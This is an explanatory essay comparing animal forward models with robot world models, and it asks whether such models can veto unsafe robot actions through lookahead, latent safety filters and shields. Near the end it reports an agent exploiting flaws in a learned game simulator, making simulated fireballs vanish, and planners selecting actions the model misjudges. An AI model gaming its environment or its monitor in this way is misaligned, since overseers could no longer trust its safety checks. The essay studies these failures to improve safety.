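# Predictive self-models and whether robots can use them to catch their own unsafe actions

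## How brains and robots predict the results of their own actions

A predictive self-model predicts how an agent's commands will affect its body and surroundings. Since the mid-twentieth century, neuroscientists have argued that animals, including people, predict the sensory effects of their movements and correct themselves when the prediction is wrong. Some robots now similarly simulate a proposed action in a learned model before carrying it out, so that a safety check can block the action if it looks unsafe.

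Lifting a mug shows where such a prediction could help. A person picking up an opaque mug has to choose a lifting force before it leaves the table, but the fingers can't sense its weight until then. Suppose the mug is full and the person thinks it is nearly empty. They could notice the mistake before sending the motor command, by imagining the lift and realizing that the planned force is too small. They could also notice it during the movement, when the mug doesn't rise at the expected moment. Or they could notice it only from the result, when the mug is still on the table or a hasty second pull has spilled the coffee.

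*Fast Feedback Responses to Categorical Sensorimotor Errors* (2023) measured how people respond when they discover a mistake during a movement. Participants repeatedly lifted an object that the experimenters occasionally made heavier. When the object did not lift off as expected, participants began to increase their upward force within about 90 milliseconds and kept increasing it until the object rose. The response was triggered by the absence of an expected sensation, which indicated that the object was too heavy for the planned force but not how much too heavy.

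### Why the senses alone are too slow

Such quick corrections are possible only because the nervous system already has an expectation. Sensory signals reach it tens to hundreds of milliseconds late, according to Kakei, Lee and colleagues (2019) in *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control*. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* reports that a visual signal takes about 30 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex and about 80 to reach the parietal cortex. In the reflexes of walking animals, travel along the nerves makes up most of the delay, from roughly 10 milliseconds in a shrew to 100 in an elephant.

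Delayed feedback gives a controller outdated information, and acting on that information causes further errors. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* (Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that steers a hand to a target using only delayed feedback. When the hand arrives, the signals still show it short of the target, so the controller keeps pushing and the hand overshoots. The controller then pulls the hand back, again using old information, and it passes the target in the other direction.

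A standard equation from control engineering gives the limits. Let x be the distance still to go, τ the delay, and k the strength of the correction, so that the hand moves at a speed proportional to the distance as it was τ seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The hand settles without overshooting as long as kτ stays below about 0.37. Above that, it swings back and forth, and above about 1.57 the swings grow. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, a hand 10 centimetres from its target can set off at up to about 37 centimetres per second without overshooting, but above about 157 it never settles. Real arms have mass and springy muscles, so these figures are illustrative, but the trade-off between speed and stability is general.

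Delays well under 100 milliseconds can also cause problems. *Priors Engaged in Long-Latency Responses to Mechanical Perturbations Suggest a Rapid Update* simulated a joint whose controller ignored a delay of 60 milliseconds. The joint could still make stable reaching movements, but it tended to become unstable when an outside force pushed it. Giving sensory feedback less weight steadied the joint but made its corrections far slower than human ones. Some movements leave no time for feedback. During a saccade, the rapid jump of the eyes from one point to another, the brain gets no feedback from vision or the eye muscles. Yet it compensates for variation in its own commands before the eye lands, as Popa and Ebner (2019) point out in *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors*. This seems to require predicting what each command will do.

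### The forward model

The predicting mechanism is usually called a forward model. *Internal models in the cerebellum* (Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, 1998) defines it as a mechanism that estimates the arm's next state from the motor command and the arm's current state, such as its position and velocity.

next state = f(state, command)

A forward model predicts the consequences of a command, while an inverse model supplies the command that would bring about a desired change.

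To make its prediction, the forward model needs a copy of the command sent to the muscles, called the efference copy. A further step converts the predicted state into the sensations expected from the joints, skin and eyes if the arm is where the model predicts. When the real sensations arrive, the nervous system can subtract the predicted sensations from them.

sensory prediction error = actual sensation − predicted sensation

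The brain's prediction is ready almost at once, but the sensation arrives later. Subtracting the late sensation from the current prediction would produce an error even when the movement was perfect. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato therefore proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, works like a Smith predictor, an engineering scheme for systems with long delays. One model predicts the arm's state immediately and guides the movement. Another holds the prediction back until the matching feedback arrives, so that the brain compares prediction and feedback for the same moment.

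Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, asked why an animal's own movements do not set off its reflexes. When the scene around a fly drifts to the right, the fly turns right to follow it. When the fly itself turns left, the scene drifts right across its eyes in the same way, but the fly does not turn back. The two researchers concluded that the motor centre sends out a copy of its command, which normally cancels the expected visual flow. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, recount the experiment behind this conclusion. Rotating a fly's head by 180 degrees reversed the visual flow, and the fly circled continuously once it began to move. If voluntary movement simply switched the reflex off, the reversal would have made no difference. Instead, the copy added to the flow it should have cancelled, so the fly's wrong prediction made its behaviour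 worse than no prediction would have.

In the same year, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry independently reached a similar view after observing that a fish swam in circles once he had rotated one of its eyes. He called the signal a corollary discharge. Many writers treat this term as a synonym for "efference copy", though it covers any motor signal that influences sensory processing. The word "copy" is also a little misleading. Whitford and Ford (2026) write in *A primer on corollary discharges* that these signals can start at many levels of the motor system and end at many levels of the sensory system, and that they need not duplicate the command exactly.

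Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed a signal that cancels an expected sensation. By 1996, Miall and Wolpert's *Forward models for physiological motor control* described a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the command, and listed several possible uses for it in planning, control and learning. The saccade and lifting results make it hard to doubt that the nervous system anticipates the effects of its commands, but it is less certain where it does so and in what form. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato wrote in 1998 that direct evidence for a forward model in the cerebellum did not yet exist. Two decades later, Popa and Ebner judged that recordings from cerebellar neurons offered "support, but not proof", and *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, still calls internal models a hypothesis. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* notes that neuroscientists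 often take that hypothesis for granted.

### Policies, world models and monitors

A robot's policy is the part of its software that chooses actions from observations. Many policies for robot arms come from imitation learning, in which engineers record people operating the robot and train a network to reproduce what they did. In *Imagining Before Acting*, a thesis on robot manipulation, Pan (2026) describes a structural weakness of such policies, which is that they react to what the cameras show and have no mechanism for predicting or evaluating the outcome of their own actions.

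Many policies also output several actions at once, called an action chunk. In the standard procedure, as *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) describes it, the policy predicts H actions, and the robot executes the first h before it observes the scene again and replans. If a robot sends 20 commands a second and h is 8, it acts for 0.4 seconds on a single observation. Chunking thus gives robots a feedback delay of the same order as the one slow nerves cause in animals, or longer.

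A world model supplies the missing prediction. It is a learned model that predicts future observations or internal states from the present state and a proposed action. The term covers a wide range of systems. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, includes video generators, models of three-dimensional scenes and learned simulators, and it separates what a model predicts from how the prediction affects the robot's actions. The type that matters most here makes its predictions in a compressed description of the scene, the latent state, and has three parts:

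- An encoder turns a camera image, and often the joint readings too, into the latent state.
- A latent dynamics model takes the latent state and an action and computes the next latent state. Applied again and again, it carries the prediction through a whole chunk.
- A readout turns the predicted latent state into something usable, such as a picture, a distance to the goal or a score for how likely the robot is to fail.

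The middle part has the same form as a forward model, next state = f(state, command), with the proposed action serving as the efference copy. The readout deserves as much attention. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) notes that a model may render plausible frames while missing the dynamics that matter for action. A sharp picture of a full cup in the gripper is of little use to a robot about to lift it if the model has the coffee level wrong.

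Simulating a proposed action in this way is called lookahead. A safety filter can use the result to allow the action or replace it with a safer one. A runtime monitor watches the robot while it acts and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. A monitor can do this by encoding each new camera image and measuring how far the resulting latent state is from the predicted one. This distance is the robot's version of a sensory prediction error. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) uses the same comparison to switch plans rather than raise an alarm. The system keeps several candidate chunks, predicts the latent states each would produce, and during execution follows the chunk whose prediction best matches what the robot observes.

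A world model only partly resembles a forward model of the body. A forward model of the arm covers one arm, which its owner has moved since birth. A world model must also cover the surroundings, such as the cup, the liquid in it, the table, and a person's hand reaching across. It is trained mostly on recorded data, and engineers commonly fix its parameters before the robot goes to work, whereas on the standard account, sensory prediction errors keep retraining the brain's forward model. A forward model by definition bases its predictions on actions, but a world model can fail to do so. Pan reports that world models "can silently ignore actions while producing excellent predictions", presumably because much of what happens next in a recording can be predicted from the scene alone.

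In *DREAM-Chunk*, the world model and the policy are separate networks, but they learn from the same demonstrations, so a situation missing from the recordings is missing from the training of both. A world-action model generates the actions and the predicted future in a single network. In *GAWM* (2026), a compact example, the action decoder takes the network's forecasts of the scene as input, and during training the error in the actions flows back through those forecasts into the predictor. What the network learns to forecast therefore depends partly on what helped it reproduce the demonstrated actions. This may well make the forecast more useful for control, but it also makes it a less independent check on whether the action is a good one.

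### Estimating, correcting and vetoing

A prediction can help estimate the present state, help correct a movement under way, or be used to veto an action that has not begun. Claims about self-models often confuse these three uses.

The clearest demonstration of estimation is an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*. Eight people each made 300 arm movements in the dark. They saw the arm for two seconds, the light went out, they moved the hand along a line until a tone sounded, and then they marked where they thought the thumb was. On average they overestimated how far it had moved. The overestimate grew for the first second to about 0.9 centimetres and then slowly shrank. Neither the commands alone nor the senses alone could account for this rise and fall. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining the two, could:

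rate of change of estimate = A·(estimate) + B·(command) + K·(actual sensation − predicted sensation)

The terms with A and B are the forward model. The term with K is the correction, in which K sets the weight given to the sensory prediction error. To fit the data, the researchers had to make the forward model overestimate the effect of force on the arm. The resulting error grew while the forward model dominated, and sensory feedback then reduced it.

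When the same equation is used to decide whether to veto an action, the action has not happened yet, so there is no actual sensation and the K term drops out. The forward model then runs on its own output, step after step, with no sensation to correct its fault. People's good sense of where their hand is in the dark is therefore weak evidence of how well they could predict the end of a movement they have not made. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan list choosing between possible actions among the theoretical uses of a forward model, but their experiment did not test it.

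Correction also differs from a veto in that it can work when the prediction is wrong. The lifter expected the heavy object to be light, and the correction worked because the object stayed on the table, contradicting that prediction. A veto based on the same prediction would have let the lift go ahead, since a light object needs no more force than the lifter had planned.

Results from robots need the same care. *DREAM-Chunk* makes its comparison once the robot is moving, so good results there are evidence about correction. Pan's system simulates candidate chunks beforehand and ranks them, which is closer to a veto but easier, because the model only has to place better actions above worse ones. Refusing an action requires correctly judging whether it is safe at all, including when every candidate is bad.

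There are three views on how far a robot can rely on its own predictions to avoid unsafe actions. The first is that simulating each action in a learned world model catches many errors before the robot moves, the only time they can be caught before doing any harm. The second is that a check built on the robot's own model inherits that model's mistakes without revealing them, so it approves unsafe actions that the model wrongly predicts are safe. The third emphasizes comparing every prediction with what then happens, so that a wrong prediction shows up as a mismatch while there may still be time to stop.

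## The case for simulating an action before taking it

Some failures become unavoidable before they are visible. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that grips an open bag of sweets by its closed end and pulls it up sharply. For a moment all the sweets are still in the bag, but the arm can no longer stop them from spilling. A check on the present scene finds no problem before the pull or just after it, and detects the failure only once the sweets are on the table.

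Supporters of lookahead conclude that a safety check should judge an action's consequences before the robot moves. Da Costa, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) call this principle predictive safety in *A Survey on Predictive Safety in Embodied AI*. They argue that someone can correct a chatbot's false statement, but a robot that misjudges its grip may break an object or injure a person.

### The consequence engine

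The idea is older than learned world models. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out its options there and prepare for situations before they arose. The roboticist Alan Winfield built a version for robots, which he called a consequence engine. A simulator inside the robot tests each possible next action and steers the robot away from dangerous ones. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, compares the engine to a governor because it only moderates the choices of the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it.

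Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested the engine in a model corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. Five small wheeled robots wandered around the corridor, avoiding only what came within a few centimetres. A sixth robot had to reach the far end while keeping the others at least 22 centimetres away. Every half second, its engine copied the positions of all the robots into a simulator and simulated each candidate action. Any action that brought another robot too close lost many points, and the robot took the action with the highest score. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 30 actions for 10 seconds each.

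The researchers compared this robot with one that drove straight ahead and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something. In 54 runs of each with real robots, the share of time that another robot spent inside the 22-centimetre zone fell from 25.2% to 2.0%, and in simulation it fell from 22.3% to 0.3%. The safer robot travelled 37% further and took 61% longer. Winfield later described the danger as falling to zero for a small increase in distance, which slightly overstates the reduction in danger and understates the extra distance.

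The engine's model was unusually good. The researchers wrote it by hand, the simulated robots ran the same control code as the real ones, and a motion-capture system measured the robots' positions with almost no noise. The experiment therefore shows how much lookahead helps when the predictions are nearly right. In a follow-up, two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on, each predicting that the other would keep going straight. In one of five runs, both turned into the same path at the same moment and shuffled about before passing safely.

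Looking further ahead did not always help either. Blum and colleagues point out that a robot simulating far enough into the future would almost certainly find danger at the end of every action, and would stop moving. Part of the problem was that the engine followed each action to the end of the simulation, as though the robot could not choose again half a second later. A better test of an action's safety is whether the robot could still escape if it made the best possible choices afterward.

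### Finding the states that are already lost

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, starts from a set of failure states and works backwards to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid them. Engineers have mostly applied it to collisions, because it needs equations for how the scene changes and a formula for what counts as failure. Both are hard to write down for sweets in a soft bag, so Nakamura and colleagues learned them from recordings. They call the result a latent safety filter.

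The researchers first built the world model. They used a ready-made image network as the encoder and trained the latent dynamics model on recordings of a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. There were 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifts that kept the sweets in the bag and 150 of lifts that spilled them.

To define failure, one of the researchers then marked the frame in the recordings where each spill began, which took about two and a half hours. The team used these labels to train a failure classifier, a small network that gives each latent state z a score l(z). The score is positive if the scene looks safe and negative if the failure has happened. Because the classifier scores each state on its own, it would not flag a bag whose contents are about to fall out.

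The safety value V corrects this by taking the future into account:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }, where z′ = f(z, a)

Here z is the present latent state, a is any action open to the robot, f is the latent dynamics model and z′ is the next state f predicts. V(z) is the lowest classifier score the robot would meet from z onwards if it always acted as safely as possible. The equation uses "max" because the robot can choose its safest action, and "min" because a single failure counts however well things go before or after it. If V(z) is below zero, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does, even if the scene still looks fine.

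Suppose a bag of sweets has only three states: held still, yanked and spilled. While the bag is still, the arm can keep holding it or yank it. After a yank, every action leads to a spill, which is permanent.

| State | Classifier score l | Possible next states | Safety value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 1 | Held, yanked | 1 |
| Yanked | 0.4 | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 |

The value of "yanked" is the smaller of its own score, 0.4, and the best value it can lead to, −1. So V(yanked) = −1, although nothing has spilled yet.

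To check a proposed action, the filter predicts the next state and computes its value. In the hardware experiments, the action went ahead if the value was above 0.3. Otherwise, the backup policy substituted the action it had learned was safest. In theory the threshold could be zero, but a higher one leaves room for error and delay. In the example, the filter rejects the yank while the bag is still upright and full. If the filter had only applied the classifier to the predicted next state, the yank would have passed, since the yanked bag scores 0.4.

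The example also exposes a gap in the equation. "Held" can lead back to itself, so its value appears on both sides, and any number from −1 to 1 satisfies the rule. The intended answer is 1, because the robot can hold the bag safely forever. To make the answer unique, Nakamura and colleagues used a slightly different version:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

When γ is just below 1, the only solution for "held" is 1. At their setting of 0.9999, the value of "yanked" is −0.99986, which makes no practical difference.

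A real latent state has far too many possible values to list in a table. In the hardware experiment, each camera image alone became 98,304 numbers. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning (trial and error) inside the world model to train one network to estimate V and another to serve as the backup policy. This training doesn't spill any real sweets. It also doesn't depend on which policy will later control the robot, so the same filter can monitor several policies or a human operator.

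### Results with blocks and sweets

The benefit of the safety value is clearest in a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one unsafe sequence of 28 steps, the classifier detected failure only at the last step, when the red blocks had fallen, while the safety value fell below zero at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised safe completions from 64% to 80%. Training had already penalized the unfiltered policy for toppling blocks, so the filter caught failures that the penalty had not removed.

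For the hardware test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy. It learned to copy 100 recorded lifts by the closed end of the bag, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. When this policy handled an unsealed bag, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those spills were a single sweet, and the fourth was about a quarter of the bag. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 3 times in 100, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

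A good policy, which gripped the bag by the middle, dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. This comparison matters because a filter could prevent every spill by refusing to lift anything. The filter also stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards, but let the operator slide it from side to side more slowly. The hardware tests did not include a filter that checked only the present scene, so the direct evidence that looking ahead made the difference comes from the simulated blocks.

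The researchers then replayed a lift that they knew would spill the sweets, using bags and a background that were new to the filter. It still prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from the usual red bag on a black cloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. With the classic M&M's, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognized all of these as bags of sweets, but the dynamics model had learned how only one kind of bag behaves.

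### Shields with a ready-made backup plan

An older method, model-predictive shielding, also checks whether the robot could still recover after a proposed action, but it tests only one way of recovering. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) assumes that engineers already have a backup policy and a set of resting states where that policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The shield simulates the proposed action, then up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches a resting state without passing through an unsafe state, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup policy for that step.

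Bastani's example is a robot that has to run as fast as possible without falling over. The backup policy slows it to a standstill and then keeps it balanced. At each step, the shield checks whether the robot could still stop safely after its next stride. If not, the robot starts to slow down, and it can resume running as soon as the check succeeds.

Bastani proves that this keeps the robot safe. The robot starts in a state from which the backup policy works, and it takes a proposed action only if the backup policy will also work from the next state. If the check fails, the robot can use the backup policy immediately, because the previous check showed that it works from the current state. The proof requires exact knowledge of how the robot moves and accurate perception of the obstacles around it.

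A latent safety filter gives up this proof to cover a wider range of hazards. It doesn't need a backup policy in advance, since it learns one along with the safety value. It also has no fixed horizon, because V covers everything that may follow, while the robot simulates only one step at a time. A shield is only as permissive as its backup policy, so a clumsy policy makes it block actions from which a better policy could have recovered.

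Later work has loosened some of these requirements. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses the backup policy to test whether the robot can recover, but when it rejects an action, it plans a replacement that also serves the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data and ensures safety with high probability rather than certainty. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies shielding to a learned world model. It simulates a chunk of 16 actions and records the highest probability of failure. This check can miss a failure that becomes visible only after the sixteenth action, which the safety value was meant to cover.

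### Choosing among several simulated actions

A robot can also use lookahead to rank candidate actions, as Pan's system does. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, observe that a policy that often fails may still produce good plans some of the time. A robot asked to serve a cup of water might sometimes take it by the handle and sometimes put its fingers in the water. Judging a plan is often easier than producing one, so a separate system may be able to pick out the good ones.

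FOREWARN samples 100 plans from the policy and groups them into six distinct options. A world model predicts the latent states that each option would produce over 64 steps, or about four seconds. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, is trained to turn these latent states into short descriptions such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". It then compares the six descriptions with the user's instructions and chooses a plan.

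In 20 trials per task on a real arm, FOREWARN raised the success rate from 30% to 80% for picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% for a bag of crisps and from 10% to 70% for moving a fork into a bowl. The gain depended on the world model. When the researchers removed it and had the vision-language model judge the planned movements directly, success was only 40%, 20% and 20%. Descriptions based on predicted states were almost as accurate as those based on what the cameras later recorded (82% correct, compared with 85%).

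A much simpler classifier, which labelled each predicted outcome as a success or a failure, did just as well on these tasks but failed when the instructions changed. When told that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the robot needed to grip the rim instead. FOREWARN still succeeded in 80% of trials, while the classifier never did, because it had learned a fixed definition of success. However, FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to make a decision, of which the world model accounts for only 0.1, so it could not check actions 15 times a second as the latent safety filter does.

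Choosing among plans works only if at least one of them is good. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested this with a policy that acts on images and written instructions. Using a world model to choose among eight proposals raised average success on sixteen tasks from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) uses three separately trained models to predict the outcome of every candidate and accounts for their disagreement. This may reduce the influence of one model's mistake, but it cannot add a good action that the policy never proposed.

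### Combining prediction with a physics-based shield

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a learned world model to rank possible actions and a separate shield to decide which are allowed, because the highest-ranked action may still be unsafe. The world model simulates up to two seconds of each action and estimates progress, the risk of collision and the risk of getting stuck. The shield then applies eight fixed checks based on the robot's shape and mechanics, such as whether the arm's path is clear, whether the joints stay within their limits and whether the robot could still brake in time. The robot takes the highest-ranked action that passes all eight. If none does, it tries in turn to stop, back up, find a new plan and call a human operator.

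The designers used a separate shield rather than a large ranking penalty for predicted collisions like the one in the consequence engine. They argue that no finite penalty is enough, because a sufficiently miscalibrated model could still rank an unsafe action first. Their own collision predictor missed 14% of collisions. An error in the world model can still lead to a poor choice among the actions the shield allows, but it can't make the shield allow a forbidden one.

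Zhong and colleagues, who work at a robotics company, tested the parts separately and together in 600 simulated runs each:

| System | Task success | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With the shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With learned ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

Learned prediction alone halved collisions. The shield reduced them further but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the ranking to the shield mainly helped the robot finish its task. The combined system had a statistically significant advantage in success rate over the shield alone, but its three-point advantage over ranking alone was not significant.

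For ordinary collisions, then, fixed checks seem to do better than a learned forecast, and they are faster. The shield took 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, compared with 590 for the full decision. But such a shield covers only hazards that engineers can describe in advance. A sharp pull on a bag of sweets could pass all eight checks, since none concerns what is in the bag. The case for learned lookahead is therefore strongest for spills, toppling and other failures that people recognize easily but cannot reduce to a formula.

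### What lookahead depends on

The world model has to predict those failures correctly. Classical reachability assumes that engineers know how the system moves. A latent safety filter relies on learned dynamics instead, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in those dynamics can spread into the values the filter computes. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can protect only against outcomes the model can predict, which is why the training data had to include spills. When they trained a simulated car's world model without right turns, the resulting filter classed a collision as unavoidable whenever only a right turn could have prevented it. That error made the filter too cautious, but a model trained without spills would probably lead it to allow actions that cause them. Some newer filters become more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been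 poor.

The latent state must also represent the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that if a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. An ordinary camera does not record heat, for example. In 17 of 20 trials in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a camera-only filter failed to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate in time.

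Finally, refusing an action helps only if the robot has something safer to do. Stopping is often the obvious choice, but if a robot stops while a pan is on a hotplate, the pan keeps heating. Bastani's proof assumes a working backup policy, while a latent safety filter learns one inside the same world model used to evaluate actions. An error in that model can therefore affect both the backup policy and the evaluation that triggers it. Even a sound backup policy can disrupt a task if it takes over abruptly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, warns of this problem in latent filters but still describes them as indispensable for hazards that are hard to model.

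## The case that a self-model hides its own errors

A world model can make a mistake that a safety check built on it cannot detect. In the earlier three-state example of a bag of sweets, suppose the model has one transition wrong and predicts that a yanked bag goes back to being held, with every sweet still inside. A model might learn this from recordings with many sharp pulls on sealed bags and few spills. The failure classifier and the rest of the model are still correct.

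| State | Classifier score l | Next states in the faulty model | V, correct model | V, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 1 | Held, yanked | 1 | 1 |
| Yanked | 0.4 | Held | −1 | 0.4 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 | −1 |

The value of "yanked" is now min{0.4, 1} = 0.4. That is above the 0.3 threshold that Nakamura and colleagues used, so their filter would approve this yank and the sweets would fall out.

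No number in the calculation looks abnormal. The values satisfy the equation exactly, and a correct model would also give 0.4 if the robot really could recover the bag. Simulating more steps would not help, because the model would keep predicting that the robot is holding the bag. The backup policy would not help either, because it learned from the same faulty model.

False alarms are easier to notice than wrong approvals. If the model wrongly predicted spills, the robot would refuse harmless lifts and its operators would soon ask why. They can't tell a wrong approval from a right one until something breaks. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. It finds that scores from the robot's own policy or world model are the easiest to obtain, but that a model gives a high score to a failure it does not recognize.

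### Shared blind spots

A check is most useful when it fails in different situations from the policy. Suppose 5% of proposed actions are unsafe and the check misses 10% of those, regardless of why the policy proposed them. Then 0.5% of all actions are unsafe and pass anyway. Now suppose half of the unsafe actions lie in a blind spot common to the policy and the check, where the check misses everything:

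2.5% + (10% × 2.5%) = 2.75%

The blind spot lets through more than five times as many unsafe actions. Engineers who tested the check only on failures outside it would measure a 10% miss rate, although the true rate is 55%. A second check with the same blind spot would barely help. Even if it caught 90% of the remaining errors outside the blind spot, 2.525% of all actions would still be unsafe and approved.

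Shared sensors are one reason a self-model can hide its own errors. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of an action model and a safety layer that use the same camera view, partly blocked by a pallet. The safety layer may confirm the action model's mistake. The paper lists three remedies, none of which involves a better forecast from the same view: extra sensors, more cautious behaviour when something blocks the view, and physical limits on the workspace.

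Shared training is another cause. The sharing is greatest in a world-action model, where one network produces both the action and the forecast. Two research groups altered the forecasts of such networks to see how much the actions depended on them.

In *Forward Dynamics Models*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested FastWAM-Joint, a network that gradually refines random noise into an action chunk and a video of the future. Partway through this process, they added noise to the imagined video but left the camera image and the unfinished actions unchanged. At the strongest noise setting, the error in the final actions rose by 4.4% and 5.5% on two simulated benchmarks, and by only 0.2% to 1.2% on five real-robot tasks.

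Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, compared two ways of damaging the imagined frames. Blending in noise, at up to half strength, changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Reversing the order of the frames changed the actions by about 2.4% on familiar tasks. When the researchers altered conditions such as lighting, camera position and layout, reversing the order changed the actions by 13% to 14% and cut success by 24% to 32%. The networks relied much more on the order of events in the forecast than on its exact content.

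This tolerance helps with control, since a blurry forecast does little harm. But it also makes a sensible-looking forecast weak evidence that the accompanying action is sound, because the network might have produced nearly the same action with a worse forecast. Neither group tested the most relevant case, a clear and coherent forecast with the wrong ending, such as one that shows a lift but not the spill that would follow.

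Ma and colleagues also built a network that predicts the future from the internal features behind the action. The network does not use this forecast to produce the action, so a bad forecast cannot corrupt the action. During training, errors in the forecast still adjust those features. Once deployed, the robot skips the forecast, which cuts the time per action chunk from 447 to 253 milliseconds.

In 100 trials across five real tasks, the video-based version succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the same policy trained without any prediction of the future. FastWAM-Joint succeeded 78% of the time, and the gap between 78% and 83% could be chance. Learning to predict therefore seems to improve a policy even if the robot never uses a prediction. The design stops forecast errors from reaching the actions, but it also leaves no forecast for checking whether those actions are safe. If engineers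 turned the forecast back on as a check, it would still depend on the same training data and features as the action.

### When a search finds the model's mistakes

Choosing among many candidates gives a model more chances to be wrong. Suppose a robot considers 20 actions, all of them unsafe, and the model has an independent 5% chance of scoring each one as safe. The chance that at least one passes is

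1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A model that misjudges one action will often misjudge similar ones, so real errors are not independent and the true figure could be much lower. But a search makes matters worse in another way, because it selects actions with high scores, and some actions can score high only because the model misjudged them.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes training an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulation of a video game, then moving it to the real game. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick worked in the real game.

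The researchers could adjust how random the simulation was. At the lowest setting, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the simulation, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for random play. The simulated monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from. With much more randomness, it survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. The randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, though too much made the game too hard to learn.

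Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, analysed the same problem in current robot planners. Their planner gives each action sequence a cost, the distance between its predicted outcome and a picture of the goal, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. The predicted cost is the real cost plus an error:

predicted cost = real cost + ε

If the candidates are about equally good, the planner mostly picks the one whose score is most overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. For N candidates with independent, normally distributed errors of typical size σ, the planner overestimates its chosen candidate by about σ√(2 log N), which is roughly 4σ for 4,500 candidates. This formula is only a guide because it assumes a fixed set of candidates, whereas a real planner keeps generating new ones near those it currently scores highest.

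The researchers tested the idea on 112 short tasks from Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems for which they already had working solutions. In one task, the model predicted that the planner's chosen action would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Within a task, scoring plans by their real outcomes ranked a successful plan above a failed one 98% of the time. Scoring them by their predicted outcomes did so only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance. A search four times larger found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43 with one world model and from 27 to 34 with another, and neither change was statistically clear.

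On a separate set of 168 tasks, averaging the movements in 30 similar demonstrations solved 127, while using a world model to pick the best of the same 30 solved at most 87.

But a larger search isn't always harmful. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, most failures happened because the search never found the working solution, which the model would have scored higher than the one selected. The result depended on how accurate the model was. Storing one model's parameters at much lower precision raised the share of failures caused by bad scoring from 22% to 91%.

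Restricting the search reduces the exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates close to the policy's own action, because implausible actions take the world model outside its training data. The candidates still have to vary enough to include a correction. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) gives an example in which no action was obviously implausible. A plan worked after four rounds of refinement but failed after twelve, even though the model then scored it better.

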